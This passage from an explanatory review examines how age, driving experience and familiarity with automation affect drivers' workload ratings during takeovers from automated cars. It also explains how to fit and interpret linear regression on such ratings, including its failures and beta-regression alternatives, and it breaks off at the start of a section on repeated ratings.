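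Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Li and colleagues' drivers had more to catch up on because they were reading, which takes the eyes off the road, while Körber and colleagues' drivers were talking on the phone, which doesn't. Körber and colleagues also gave only 7 seconds' warning, while Li and colleagues' takeover was not urgent. Drivers with plenty of time may choose to respond later. If older drivers are more cautious, they could be taking longer because they look around first, which might make the takeover feel easier.

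Clark's results complicate that explanation. Older drivers benefited more than younger ones from the longer of two warnings, responding sooner. Clark also noticed that older drivers who were more absorbed in another activity tended to brake harder.

Takeover time rose with age in a model that Gold and colleagues fitted to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. Age was one of the five predictors they kept, as Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*. But the younger and older drivers were different people, so the rise could come from ageing, generational habits or differences in who volunteers.

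Results on takeover quality are also mixed. *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* reports no significant differences in driving performance between young, adult and senior drivers, or between watching a film, reading and supervising the car before the takeover. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that older drivers steered less steadily and kept larger safety margins when they had been doing another task. In their demanding scenario, a lorry stood 100 metres ahead, hidden until the car in front changed lanes, and the lane the driver had to enter had a car every 50 metres.

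Peng and colleagues also found that people with better executive function steered more steadily. Jing (2026) reports that in Level 2 takeovers, older drivers with high working memory capacity performed about as well as younger drivers. Age may therefore be a rough substitute for abilities that a researcher can test in 15 minutes. If those abilities explain the age difference, adding a test score to the analysis should also shrink the effect of age on workload ratings.

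These results all concern speed or control. The closest evidence on perceived workload comes from Liang and colleagues' models of spare capacity, in which age contributed far less than anxiety about takeovers or trust in the car.

A study of typical size in this field could easily miss an effect of age on workload ratings. In Stapel and colleagues' experiment, ratings had a standard deviation of about 17 points within each group. With that spread, a study with 35 drivers per group, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment, and one rating per driver would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, roughly the effect of the required manoeuvre in Zhang and colleagues' (2022) experiment, it would need about 180 drivers per group.

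Averaging several ratings from each driver reduces random error but doesn't remove stable differences in how people use the scale. If older drivers tend to avoid high numbers, a study could find similar ratings across age groups even though the older drivers experienced more workload. Subtracting each driver's rating of a manual baseline drive partly corrects for this. But manual driving may also be more demanding for older drivers, in which case the subtraction would hide part of the age effect.

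Recruitment can also hide an effect of age. Peng and colleagues' participants were active drivers in normal health, and 90% of them drove more than 1,000 km a year. Older people who find driving hard have often cut down or stopped, so the 73-year-olds who come to a simulator are likely to be more capable than average for their age.

### Novices and experienced drivers

*Mental workload and driving*, a review of research on manual driving, attributes novices' higher workload to deliberate control of the car, much of which becomes automatic with practice. According to the review, experienced drivers are likely to rely on automatic control mainly in simple, monotonous situations, and novices are likely to need more deliberate control than experienced drivers in complex ones.

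It is less clear how much of this applies to takeovers. An experienced driver has steered around many obstacles, but may never have done so a few seconds after reading a message. Experience should make the manoeuvre easier, but may not help the driver stop reading and work out what is happening.

Published comparisons mostly measure performance rather than workload. In *Are novice drivers competent to take over control*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe their study as the first of manual driving experience and takeover performance at Level 3, and they also examine how experience combines with the time budget and the task before the takeover. In *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration. Drivers in that study took over faster in denser traffic, the opposite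 of the pattern in Körber and colleagues' data, so its results may not apply to other roads and driving cultures.

Experts may steer more smoothly because experience makes the manoeuvre easier, but they could also do so by trying harder. Effort ratings could help separate these explanations, because experts should report less effort if experience makes the takeover less demanding.

Experienced drivers may also behave differently before the takeover request. He and Donmez (2019) conclude that, when using automation, they engage in other tasks more conservatively than novices do. A novice who is absorbed in another task when the request comes faces a harder takeover, so part of any difference in workload ratings could come from what each group was doing beforehand. A researcher could estimate how much by running one version of the experiment with an assigned task and another in which drivers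 choose what to do.

Stapel and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on ratings. They correlated drivers' annual mileage with their NASA-TLX scores for each of two groups in four driving conditions. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, so people who drove more tended to report less workload, but none was significant. With eight people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to reach the usual significance threshold, and the strongest negative one was −0.45. The correlations are also not independent, because each group produced four of them.

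People who find driving tiring may drive less, so even a strong correlation between higher mileage and lower workload would not show that driving more makes it feel easier. Comparisons of novices and experts also mix the effects of experience and age unless the researcher recruits older novices or young drivers with high mileage.

A researcher can test whether driving experience helps with regaining control or only with the manoeuvre that follows. Novice and expert drivers would avoid the same stopped car twice, once while already driving by hand and once after a takeover request. Suppose novices rate the workload of the manual version at 50 and experts rate it at 35. If they rate the takeover at 65 and 50, the gap is still 15 points, and experience probably helps only with the manoeuvre. If the experts instead rate the takeover at 40, the gap grows to 25 points, and experience seems to help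 with regaining control as well.

### Tesla owners and newcomers on the motorway

Stapel and colleagues compared drivers with and without automation experience on Dutch motorways in March 2017. Eight were Tesla owners, seven of whom used Autopilot daily, and eight had never used driving automation. All drove the same rented Tesla Model S. Because its Autopilot is a Level 2 system, the experiment measured the workload of supervising automation rather than taking over from it.

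Each driver completed four drives in random order, one by hand and one with Autopilot on each of two roads. One road was the busy Amsterdam ring road, where traffic kept merging and leaving, and the other was a straight, quiet motorway. After each drive, the driver filled in the raw NASA-TLX.

Each drive also included a five-minute detection task. A tone sounded every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver pressed a button strapped to the right index finger as soon as they heard it. Slower responses suggest that driving leaves less attention to spare. Stapel and colleagues left out tones during lane changes and slow traffic because those situations would have distorted the comparison. The table shows the averages, with workload converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

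| Drive | Workload, Tesla owners | Workload, newcomers | Reaction time, Tesla owners | Reaction time, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road, by hand | 48.3 | 42.6 | 491 ms | 460 ms |
| Busy road, Autopilot | 24.3 | 42.9 | 548 ms | 532 ms |
| Quiet road, by hand | 32.0 | 29.6 | 386 ms | 420 ms |
| Quiet road, Autopilot | 10.2 | 24.7 | 379 ms | 451 ms |

Averaged over both roads, Autopilot lowered the owners' ratings by 22.9 points and the newcomers' by 2.3. The difference between these changes is significant (p = 0.030) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, of about 2 to 39 points. Familiarity with automation was associated with lower ratings only when the automation was on, and the two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly.

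On the detection task, however, people responded 38 milliseconds more slowly with Autopilot than when driving by hand, and the groups did not differ significantly. The slowdown was 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.065). On the busy road, owners rated their workload half as high with Autopilot as without it, but reacted 57 milliseconds more slowly.

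Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate how much attention careful supervision takes. They considered drowsiness as another explanation for the slower reactions, but drivers did not report being sleepier with Autopilot, and their reactions did not slow over time. The slowdown was also larger in busy traffic, where drowsiness is less likely.

The owners may have given low ratings because practice had made supervision feel easier. They also trusted the system more, scoring 85 out of 100 on a trust questionnaire against 68 for newcomers, and drivers who trust the car may worry less. Stapel and colleagues, who recruited the owners through a Tesla forum, note that the low ratings could instead reflect the owners' satisfaction with a car they had chosen to buy. They suggest testing owners in other makes of car or grouping drivers by their attitude to the automation.

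The ratings for manual driving provide a limited check on whether owners favored Autopilot in their answers, since an owner who wanted to praise it could rate its workload low, rate the workload of manual driving high, or do both. Owners rated manual driving 4 points higher than newcomers did, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the 20.6-point difference between the groups' changes in workload between manual driving and Autopilot. The rest comes from owners' lower ratings for Autopilot. Genuine familiarity would produce this pattern, but so would thinking well of Autopilot and having no strong view of manual driving.

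Owners had also driven more in the previous year, averaging 26,500 km against 15,000 km for newcomers. One member of the experienced group was the experiment's safety instructor, who had already watched eight other participants. Two experienced drivers drove in heavy rain, and only seven people in this group had complete questionnaire data. With groups this small, one or two unusual drivers can shift an average by several points.

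Every driver drove both by hand and with Autopilot, in random order, so comparing the two shows that switching on the automation changed how these drivers rated their workload. The comparison between owners and newcomers is weaker evidence. It can't show that experience caused the difference, because people who find Autopilot relaxing are more likely to buy the car and keep using it.

Results from other road studies of newcomers vary widely. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* tested drivers who had no experience of partial automation and found no difference in workload between partially automated and manual driving. Stapel and colleagues cite a study by Banks and Stanton in which newcomers rated their workload at 42 in a prototype automated car and 27 in manual driving. Those drivers also had to perform three lane manoeuvres and answer interview questions, and the automation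 had problems.

In simulators, drivers new to automation usually report less workload with it than without it. Stapel and colleagues suspect this is because a simulator doesn't feel dangerous. If so, simulator studies may also understate the effect of familiarity on takeover ratings, since newcomers who would be nervous in a real car have little reason to be nervous in a simulator.

### From supervision to takeovers

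Familiarity with automation could either lower or raise the workload of a takeover. A driver who has used automation for months knows roughly when it fails, and may recognise a takeover request sooner. But familiar drivers may pay less attention beforehand. In a road study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, described by Stapel and colleagues, owners of a car with Level 2 automation took shorter looks at the road than newcomers. They also looked at another task for longer, especially with the automation on. At Level 3, drivers who have learned to relax may have more to catch up on when the request comes.

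Stapel and colleagues also summarise a study by Eriksson and colleagues, in which drivers with experience of automation took back control of a Tesla on the road 1.5 seconds (32%) faster than newcomers did in a simulator. Both groups reported low workload, with no significant difference between them. The groups differed in both familiarity and setting, so either could explain the difference in speed. Setting could also have hidden an effect of familiarity on workload, because a real road might raise workload by as much as familiarity lowers it. The takeovers were also not critical, so there was little workload for familiarity to reduce.

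In Ansar and Farooq's virtual-reality study, drivers more familiar with automation reported lower workload in discretionary takeovers, but there was no significant difference in mandatory ones. This fits the idea that knowing the system helps most when drivers choose when to take over, though the comparison is also between different people.

### Practice and training

Practice is the easiest kind of familiarity to study because researchers can provide it. They can follow the same drivers through several takeovers, so age, mileage and any habit of giving high ratings stay constant. The evidence on how practice affects takeover speed is fairly consistent. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers looked up and put their hands on the wheel sooner after repeated takeovers. Gold and colleagues' model of 753 takeovers also includes repetition as a predictor.

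A fall in workload ratings over a session is harder to interpret. In a road study by Heikoop and colleagues, summarised by Stapel and colleagues, professional drivers supervised a Tesla after 30 minutes of training on a test track. Their workload ratings averaged 19 out of 100 and fell during the trip. Stapel and colleagues attribute the fall to drivers getting used to the car. But the drivers also reported becoming less engaged, so boredom could explain part of it. The study also measured workload during supervision rather than during takeovers.

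Stapel and colleagues' heart-rate data are similar. The newcomers' heart rates fell by 0.034 beats per minute for every minute of the experiment, or about 3 beats per minute over an hour and a half, while the owners' did not change. The newcomers may have been getting used to the car or getting over their nerves about taking part.

Experiments that balance the order of takeovers across drivers already contain the data needed to measure how practice affects workload. In Liang and colleagues' simulator experiment, for example, a researcher could average the demand ratings for drivers' first takeover, their second, and so on to the ninth, and see whether the averages fall. The drivers had already practised for ten minutes, so the averages would miss whatever they learned from the practice takeovers.

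Those first takeovers matter most for everyday driving. Someone who uses a Level 3 car may go weeks without a takeover request, whereas a study participant may face nine or more in an afternoon. Averaging over a session could therefore understate the workload of a driver who is out of practice. Reporting the first takeover separately requires no extra data, but the estimate will be less precise because each driver has only one.

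Training studies can provide stronger evidence about cause, because researchers can randomly assign drivers to training. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training approach for novices, which the title suggests is meant to improve their behaviour in takeovers. Better behaviour doesn't guarantee lower workload, since training may teach drivers to check mirrors and plan a manoeuvre they would otherwise have made without thinking.

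A training study that measures workload needs an untrained group that makes the same number of takeovers, to separate the effect of training from that of repetition. If trained drivers' ratings fall from 55 to 40 and untrained drivers' ratings fall from 55 to 47, repetition accounts for 8 points of the trained group's 15-point drop and training for the other 7.

Even with random assignment, training may change how drivers use the rating scale. It may show them what a very hard takeover is like, so that they rate an ordinary one lower afterwards even if it takes as much effort as before. Giving the trained and untrained groups the same hard example at the start reduces this problem. Trained drivers may also expect takeovers to feel easier and answer accordingly. An untrained group that spends the same time on an unrelated driving lesson would have similar expectations.

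Stapel and colleagues consider the 15 to 30 minutes of practice in many simulator studies too short for people to develop real experience. A second test several weeks later would show whether the lower ratings last and better reflect the long gaps between takeovers in everyday use.

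## Fitting a linear regression and reading its coefficients

Several factors make a takeover demanding for a new driver playing a phone game in heavy night traffic. Linear regression estimates how much each factor adds to the workload rating while taking the others into account. Ansar and Farooq fitted three regressions to the ratings from their virtual-reality takeovers, with driver traits and features of the drive as predictors. The coefficients are useful but easy to misread, and the paper's abstract contradicts its table on familiarity with automation.

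### The equation and least squares

A linear regression predicts a rating by adding up terms:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error

Each *x* is a predictor, such as the number of takeovers so far. Its coefficient, *b*, is the change in the predicted rating when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The constant, *b*₀, is the predicted rating when every predictor is zero. The error is the difference between a driver's actual rating and the predicted one.

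Suppose two drivers who were watching the road rate the workload of a takeover at 30 and 40, and two who were texting rate it at 50 and 70. The researcher codes texting as 1 and watching the road as 0. Software then finds the constant and coefficient that minimize the sum of the squared errors, a method called least squares. Here the constant is 35 and the coefficient is 25. The predictions are 35 and 60, the errors are −5, 5, −10 and 10, and their squares add up to 250. With the same constant, a coefficient of 20 would give a sum of 300.

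A predictor that can only be 0 or 1 is a dummy variable, and the group coded 0 is its reference group. When a dummy variable is the only predictor, the constant is the reference group's average outcome, and the coefficient is the difference between the other group's average and that one. With several predictors, each coefficient compares drivers who differ on that predictor but are alike on all the others. This comparison requires the predictors to vary separately, but age and years of driving, for example, barely do.

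A trait with more than two categories needs several dummy variables. For four age bands, a researcher would normally include three and leave one out as the reference group. If the researcher includes only one, the other three bands together become the reference group, and the coefficient compares the included band with everyone else.

### t-values and R-squared

A coefficient's *t*-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. In the texting example the standard error is 11.2, so *t* is 25 / 11.2 = 2.2. At the usual 5% level, a coefficient is significant if its *t*-value is beyond about 2 in either direction with a hundred or more ratings, or beyond 4.3 with only four. A large *t*-value means the estimate is clearly different from zero, but the effect can still be small if the estimate is precise.

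*R*-squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the model accounts for. If the researcher ignored texting and predicted the overall average of 47.5 for all four drivers, the squared errors would add up to 875. The regression reduces this to 250, so *R*-squared is 1 − 250 / 875 = 0.71.

A model fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data, so 0.71 does not measure how well the model would predict the next driver's rating. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) calls reading it that way a common misconception. To measure predictive power, a researcher has to test the model on ratings left out of the fitting.

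### How Ansar and Farooq collected the ratings

Ansar and Farooq's experiment varied four conditions: a non-driving task or none, clear weather or rain, day or night, and heavy or light traffic. This gave 16 combinations. Each of the 104 participants drove four randomly assigned combinations in a session of about 30 minutes and filled in the NASA-TLX after each drive. Beforehand, they answered questions about their age, education, driving and personality.

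About a third of the data came from earlier experiments in the same laboratory. *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq, 2023) describes the non-driving task in those experiments as reading a virtual newspaper or playing a maze game on a virtual phone. This task appears as "multitasking" in the published models.

The sample leaned heavily towards students, who made 226 of the 304 takeovers. People aged 40 or over made only 20.

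In discretionary drives, people could hand control to the car and take it back more than once. Ansar and Farooq analysed the driving in 109 first, 37 second and 14 later discretionary takeovers. They also analysed 133 mandatory takeovers and counted them all as first takeovers, so the count evidently restarts with each drive. Drivers gave their ratings at the end of a drive, so one rating may cover several discretionary takeovers.

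### The coefficients

Ansar and Farooq fitted one model to all takeovers, one to discretionary takeovers and one to mandatory ones. The table gives the main coefficients, with *t*-values in brackets. Workload runs from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.10 corresponds to 10 points on a 100-point scale. A dash means the predictor is not in that model, which is different from an estimate of zero.

| Predictor | All takeovers | Discretionary | Mandatory |
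|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.13 (1.73) | 0.192 (1.98) | 0.27 (4.36) |
| Sideways instability | 0.23 (3.68) | 0.304 (2.45) | 0.106 (1.31) |
| Number of the takeover (1st, 2nd, …) | 0.06 (2.44) | 0.063 (2.79) | – |
| Locus of control (higher = more external) | 0.20 (2.91) | 0.312 (3.85) | – |
| Familiar with automated vehicles | – | −0.059 (−1.59) | 0.104 (2.33) |
| Has ridden an automated shuttle | – | −0.153 (−3.56) | 0.248 (3.67) |
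| Aged 30–39 | 0.077 (2.69) | – | 0.069 (1.71) |
| Aged 40–60 | – | −0.425 (−2.38) | – |
| Master's degree | −0.08 (−3.26) | −0.109 (−3.28) | −0.093 (−2.07) |
| Under two years' driving | 0.13 (3.45) | 0.173 (4.99) | – |
| Multitasking | 0.07 (2.65) | 0.123 (4.19) | – |
| Daylight | 0.08 (2.56) | – | 0.099 (2.04) |
| Night with heavy traffic | 0.14 (3.81) | 0.054 (1.68) | 0.133 (2.41) |
| *R*-squared | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

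The first two models also include gender, and the first includes a category of driving licence, but none of those coefficients is significant. None of the three models includes weather.

The models seem to use fewer than 304 takeovers. The difference between two of the published fit statistics, the AIC and the BIC, depends on the number of observations. Working backwards from it gives about 264 observations for the all-takeovers model, 112 for the mandatory one and 150 for the discretionary one.

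The coefficients for being a new driver and for multitasking have the largest *t*-values in the discretionary model. New drivers rated their workload 17 points higher than otherwise similar drivers did. Multitasking was associated with ratings 12 points higher, close to the 15-point difference between mistake-finding and monitoring in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Each further takeover in a discretionary drive was associated with a workload rating 6 points higher. This coefficient is compatible with three explanations. Ansar and Farooq suggest that the burden of repeated takeovers may accumulate. If one rating covers the whole drive, drivers who took over more often also had more to include in it. Because drivers chose how often to take over, those who felt uneasy may have done so more often.

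### Reference groups that change the meaning

In the all-takeovers model, night drives in light traffic got the lowest workload ratings. They are the reference group for the daylight coefficient, because night drives in heavy traffic have their own coefficient. Compared with this group, ratings were 8 points higher in daylight and 14 points higher at night in heavy traffic. If half the night drives had heavy traffic, the night average would be 7 points above the reference group, almost the same as for daylight. The model therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of light itself, and its daylight coefficient should not be read as the overall difference between day and night.

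A similar problem affects education. Ansar and Farooq take the negative coefficient for a master's degree as a sign that higher education may go with more efficient thinking during takeovers. But PhD holders, who made 68 of the 304 takeovers, have no coefficient of their own, so they are in the reference group with people who have a bachelor's degree or less. The published coefficients therefore can't show whether PhD holders reported even less workload than people with a master's, as they should have if education itself made takeovers easier.

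The two age coefficients come from different models with different reference groups. The all-takeovers model compares drivers in their thirties with everyone younger and older, while the discretionary model compares drivers aged 40 to 60 with everyone younger. Drivers aged 40 to 60 gave ratings 42.5 points lower, the largest coefficient in the table. This is poor evidence that middle-aged drivers find takeovers easy, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 78 points and the estimate is based on only about 11 discretionary takeovers by drivers over 40.

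### Locus of control

Locus of control is the degree to which people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. The psychologist Julian Rotter developed a questionnaire to measure it. After a near miss, someone with an internal locus of control would tend to look for what they did wrong, while someone with an external one would tend to blame bad luck or the other driver.

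*Virtual Immersive Reality based Analysis of Behavioral Responses* (Djavadian, Farooq and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study from the same laboratory, scored the questionnaire from 0 (internal) to 13 (external). If Ansar and Farooq rescaled those scores to 0–1, each point on the questionnaire goes with a rise of 2.4 points out of 100 in discretionary workload. Two drivers who score 3 and 10 on the questionnaire would then differ in workload by about 17 points, as much as a new driver and an experienced one.

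Ansar and Farooq suggest that people with an internal locus of control feel more in command of a situation and so find it less taxing. This is plausible, but each driver fills in both questionnaires, and someone who tends to feel little control over their life may also tend to describe tasks as demanding, whatever the takeover was like. A measure that doesn't rely on self-report, such as heart rate, could help separate these explanations.

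Locus of control may also affect who makes a discretionary takeover. When Ansar and colleagues modelled drivers' choice to switch the automation on, those with a more external locus were less willing to do so. Earlier researchers had suggested the opposite, reasoning that people with an internal locus are more confident in their own driving. Willingness also varied considerably among drivers with similar scores.

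### One predicted rating

To predict a rating, a researcher multiplies each predictor's value by its coefficient and adds the results to the constant. For example, suppose the driver is a 25-year-old woman who has been driving for a year, has no master's degree, is unfamiliar with automated vehicles and has never ridden in an automated shuttle. She is playing the maze game in daylight and decides to take control for the first time in that drive. Her locus of control is 0.5, the middle of the scale, and her sideways instability is 0.2.

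| Term | Calculation | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 0.192 |
| First takeover | 0.063 × 1 | 0.063 |
| Sideways instability | 0.304 × 0.2 | 0.061 |
| Locus of control | 0.312 × 0.5 | 0.156 |
| Under two years' driving | 0.173 × 1 | 0.173 |
| Multitasking | 0.123 × 1 | 0.123 |
| Predicted workload | | 0.77 |

Every other predictor is 0 for this driver, so the others add nothing to the predicted rating. An otherwise identical driver who was experienced and not multitasking would have a predicted rating of 0.47.

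The calculation treats 0 and 1 as the two ends of the NASA-TLX. Ansar and Farooq describe the scores as normalised, which could instead mean that 0 is the lowest score in their data and 1 the highest. If the scores ran from 10 to 85, for example, 0.77 would correspond to a NASA-TLX score of 68. The instability index may also have been rescaled to the range in the data, in which case a value of 0.2 would be about average for a discretionary takeover.

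The published log-likelihood, another measure of fit, implies that the discretionary model's predictions are typically off by about 17 points. This driver's actual rating could easily be anywhere from the mid-40s to the top of the scale, so the model is more useful for comparing groups of drivers than for judging one person.

Typical errors also help in interpreting the *R*-squared values. *R*-squared is 0.56 for discretionary takeovers and 0.25 for mandatory ones, but the two models' typical errors differ by only about 3 points (17 and about 20). Guessing the average rating every time would give typical errors of about 25 and 23 points, respectively. Discretionary ratings varied slightly more to begin with, and the predictors accounted for more of that variation.

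### Familiarity: the abstract against the table

Ansar and Farooq's coefficients don't support the claim in their abstract that familiarity and experience with automated vehicles lowered workload in discretionary takeovers but had "an insignificant impact" on mandatory ones.

In mandatory takeovers, drivers who were familiar with automated vehicles gave ratings 10 points higher than other drivers, and those who had ridden an automated shuttle gave ratings 25 points higher. Both differences are significant. In discretionary takeovers, shuttle riders' ratings were 15 points lower, as the abstract suggests, but the 6-point reduction for familiarity is not significant even at the 10% level. The abstract therefore swaps the two results for familiarity.

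The two coefficients have to be compared directly, because one being significant and the other insignificant would not show that they differ, as the blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* points out. The coefficients for mandatory and discretionary takeovers differ by 16 points for familiarity (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 28) and by 40 points for shuttle riding (roughly 24 to 56). These intervals treat the two models as independent, which is not quite right because some people made both kinds of takeover. If the table is correct, both associations differ between the two kinds of takeover.

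The conflict may come from loose wording. In their conclusion, Ansar and Farooq refer to a "lack of alleviation" of mental demand in mandatory takeovers, which is consistent with the coefficients because they show a rise. "Insignificant" in the abstract may be meant to say the same thing. The abstract could also describe an earlier version of the model.

The table could also contain an error, but a missing minus sign is not a very good explanation, because it would have to be missing from the coefficients and *t*-values of both predictors. Both predictors are also absent from the all-takeovers model, as expected if their effects in the two kinds of takeover were opposite and roughly cancelled out. If shuttle riding had lowered workload in both kinds, it would probably have appeared in that model, which includes gender with a *t*-value of only −1.55.

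If the table is right, experienced people find mandatory takeovers more demanding, possibly because they trust the car more and become more absorbed in the maze game, or because they expect the car to cope and are more surprised when it can't. Riding in an automated shuttle, in particular, gives people practice at being a passenger, not at taking control. Alternatively, people who seek out automated vehicles may differ from others in ways the model doesn't include. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Publishing the average ratings of familiar and unfamiliar drivers for each kind of takeover would at least show whether the table or the abstract is correct.

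### Why instability can't forecast workload

A car that could predict how demanding a takeover will be could give the driver a longer warning when necessary. The prediction could use the time of day, the traffic and whether the driver is holding a phone, but not the sideways instability, because Ansar and Farooq calculated it from the four seconds after the driver took control.

They recorded the car's position ten times a second and measured how far it moved sideways between consecutive recordings. The index is the standard deviation of those distances divided by their average. It measures how uneven the sideways movement was, not how far the car moved, so a car that drifted across two lanes at a constant speed would score 0.

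*To Explain or to Predict?* illustrates the problem with wine. The barrel helps to explain a wine's quality, but it can't be used to predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the medical example of a model that predicts sepsis partly from whether the patient received antibiotics. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so the prescription stands in for the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. Instability is a less extreme case because it doesn't reveal the workload rating, but it does come from the takeover whose workload the car has to forecast.

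Instability is a legitimate predictor when describing takeovers that have already happened. A researcher could use it to estimate a missing workload rating from a recorded drive. For forecasting, the simplest solution is to refit the model without it. Deleting instability from the published equation is not enough, because the other coefficients were estimated with it in the model. The refitted model's *R*-squared would be lower, or at best the same, and would give a fairer idea of how well the car could predict workload. Another option is to forecast instability first and put that forecast into the equation, but its errors would carry over into the predicted workload.

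### Why a coefficient is not a cause

The instability coefficient could arise in at least three ways. An overloaded driver may steer badly, a driver who has just swerved may find the experience demanding, or a difficult obstacle may cause both the unstable steering and the workload. Least squares gives the same coefficient in each case. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) gives the comparable example of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. It helps doctors predict which cancer patients will develop a dangerous clot, but it is a marker of clotting, not a cause.

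Researchers did not assign participants their education, driving experience or locus of control, so the coefficients for these predictors don't establish cause and effect. Ansar and Farooq call a master's degree "a significant factor in alleviating mental stress", which suggests that earning one would make takeovers easier. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, recommend plainer wording for such results, which here would be that people with a master's degree gave lower ratings than others who were alike on the remaining predictors. The two groups may also have differed in age, income, gaming experience or how they use a rating scale.

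The evidence that multitasking affects workload is much stronger because the experimenters assigned it at random. But its coefficient doesn't include the whole effect if playing a game makes drivers steer less steadily and unsteady steering makes the takeover feel harder. The model includes instability separately, so the multitasking coefficient leaves out the effect that occurs through steering. For example, if multitasking raises the instability value by 0.1, the workload rating rises by 0.123 directly and by 0.1 × 0.304 = 0.030 through steering, for a total of 0.153.

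Discretionary takeovers raise a further problem because drivers decide whether to make them. Random assignment makes the drives with and without a game comparable. But if some drivers never took control back while playing, the takeovers made during play come from a selected group, perhaps drivers who had become bored with the game or nervous about the car. Mandatory takeovers avoid this problem because the request comes whether or not the driver wants it.

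In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading every coefficient in a table as the same kind of effect. Medical papers often print such tables as their Table 2. The right predictors to include depend on which effect the researcher wants to estimate, so one model can rarely give the full effect of everything in it, and a different cause generally needs a different model (Arnold and colleagues). To estimate the effect of multitasking, the model should leave out instability and anything else that happens after the game begins. Estimating the effect of driving experience would require age in the model, since older drivers have usually driven for longer.

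## Where linear regression fails on workload ratings and what to fit instead

Software will fit a linear regression even to workload ratings that break the model's assumptions. Ansar and Farooq's regressions on their virtual-reality takeovers have several faults of this kind, and two affect the conclusions. Familiarity with automation is no longer a significant predictor in mandatory takeovers once the analysis accounts for drivers rating more than one takeover, and the largest coefficient, for drivers over 40, is estimated from very few people. Each fault has a standard check. A linear model that accounts for repeated ratings is often good enough, but ratings on a single scale and scores near the ends of the range need a different model.

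### Predictions outside the scale

The NASA-TLX can't give a score below 0 or above 100, but a straight line has no such limits. Take Ansar and Farooq's model of discretionary takeovers and a 50-year-old woman who is familiar with automated vehicles, has ridden an automated shuttle, holds a master's degree and is not multitasking. It is her first takeover of the drive. Her sideways instability is 0.2 and her locus of control is 0.5, the same values as for the 25-year-old in the earlier example. Her predicted workload is:

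0.192 + 0.063 + 0.061 + 0.156 − 0.059 − 0.153 − 0.425 − 0.109 = −0.27

This prediction is 27 points below the bottom of the scale. If 0 instead stands for the lowest score in the data, and the scores ran from 10 to 85, the prediction would be about −10, which is still impossible. The model can also predict values above 1. It predicts 1.10 for a new driver who has the same instability, a fully external locus of control and none of the traits that lower the rating, and who makes a third takeover while multitasking at night in heavy traffic.

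A researcher can check for this fault by counting the drivers whose predicted scores fall outside the scale. Plotting the errors against the predictions also helps, because errors bunch together where scores can't go any higher or lower.

Beta regression keeps predictions within the scale by using a curve that flattens towards both ends:

ln[*μ* / (1 − *μ*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *μ* is the predicted average score, and individual scores vary around it according to a beta distribution. Both the average and the individual scores lie between 0 and 1. The coefficients are harder to interpret than those of a linear model, because the same coefficient changes the prediction by different amounts in different parts of the scale. With a coefficient of 0.5, a one-unit increase in the predictor raises a prediction of 0.50 to 0.62, but a prediction of 0.90 only to 0.94.

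The beta distribution excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1. *Unified Beta Regression Model with Random Effects* (2025), a paper on sensory ratings, therefore replaces each score *y* with (*y*(*n* − 1) + 0.5) / *n*, where *n* is the number of ratings. With 150 ratings, 0 becomes 0.003 and 1 becomes 0.997. If many scores are exactly 0 or 1, a model that allows those values is a better choice. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (2024) and *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (2025) each present one. In a simulation in the second paper, the two models predicted almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0130 and 0.0136.

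### Coefficients that rest on a few drivers

Most of the impossible prediction comes from the 42.5-point reduction for drivers aged 40 to 60. Without it, the woman's predicted workload would be 0.15, which is a possible score. Beta regression would keep the prediction within the scale, but it can't make up for a lack of older drivers.

Participants in Ansar and Farooq's experiment gave an average of 2.92 ratings each. The 20 ratings from the oldest age band, about 11 of them discretionary, therefore probably come from about seven people, and two or three relaxed drivers among them could produce a large age effect.

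The coefficient may rest on even less data than those 11 takeovers, judging by the published figures. Dividing the coefficient by its *t*-value gives a standard error of 18 points. The model's predictions are typically off by 17 points, so the average of 11 takeovers should have a standard error of about 5. An error of 18 is roughly what a single takeover would give. The same calculation for new drivers, who made about 39 discretionary takeovers, gives 3.2 points, close to the published 3.5. Either the fitted model included hardly any of the 11 takeovers, or age overlaps so much with the other predictors that the model can barely separate their effects.

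Researchers can find thin groups by counting the drivers, as well as the ratings, in each category. They can also refit the model leaving out one driver at a time. If removing one driver changes a coefficient substantially, that coefficient mostly reflects that driver's ratings. Researchers can then merge neighbouring age bands, use age in years, or recruit more drivers. Using age in years assumes that each extra year has the same effect, which also needs checking.

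### Several ratings from the same driver

The 304 ratings came from 104 drivers, and a driver who rates one takeover high will tend to rate the next one high too. Least squares treats the ratings as if each came from a different person. Familiarity with automation doesn't change between a driver's takeovers, so a second rating from the same driver provides less information about the effect of familiarity than a rating from a new driver.

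The design effect measures how much information this costs:

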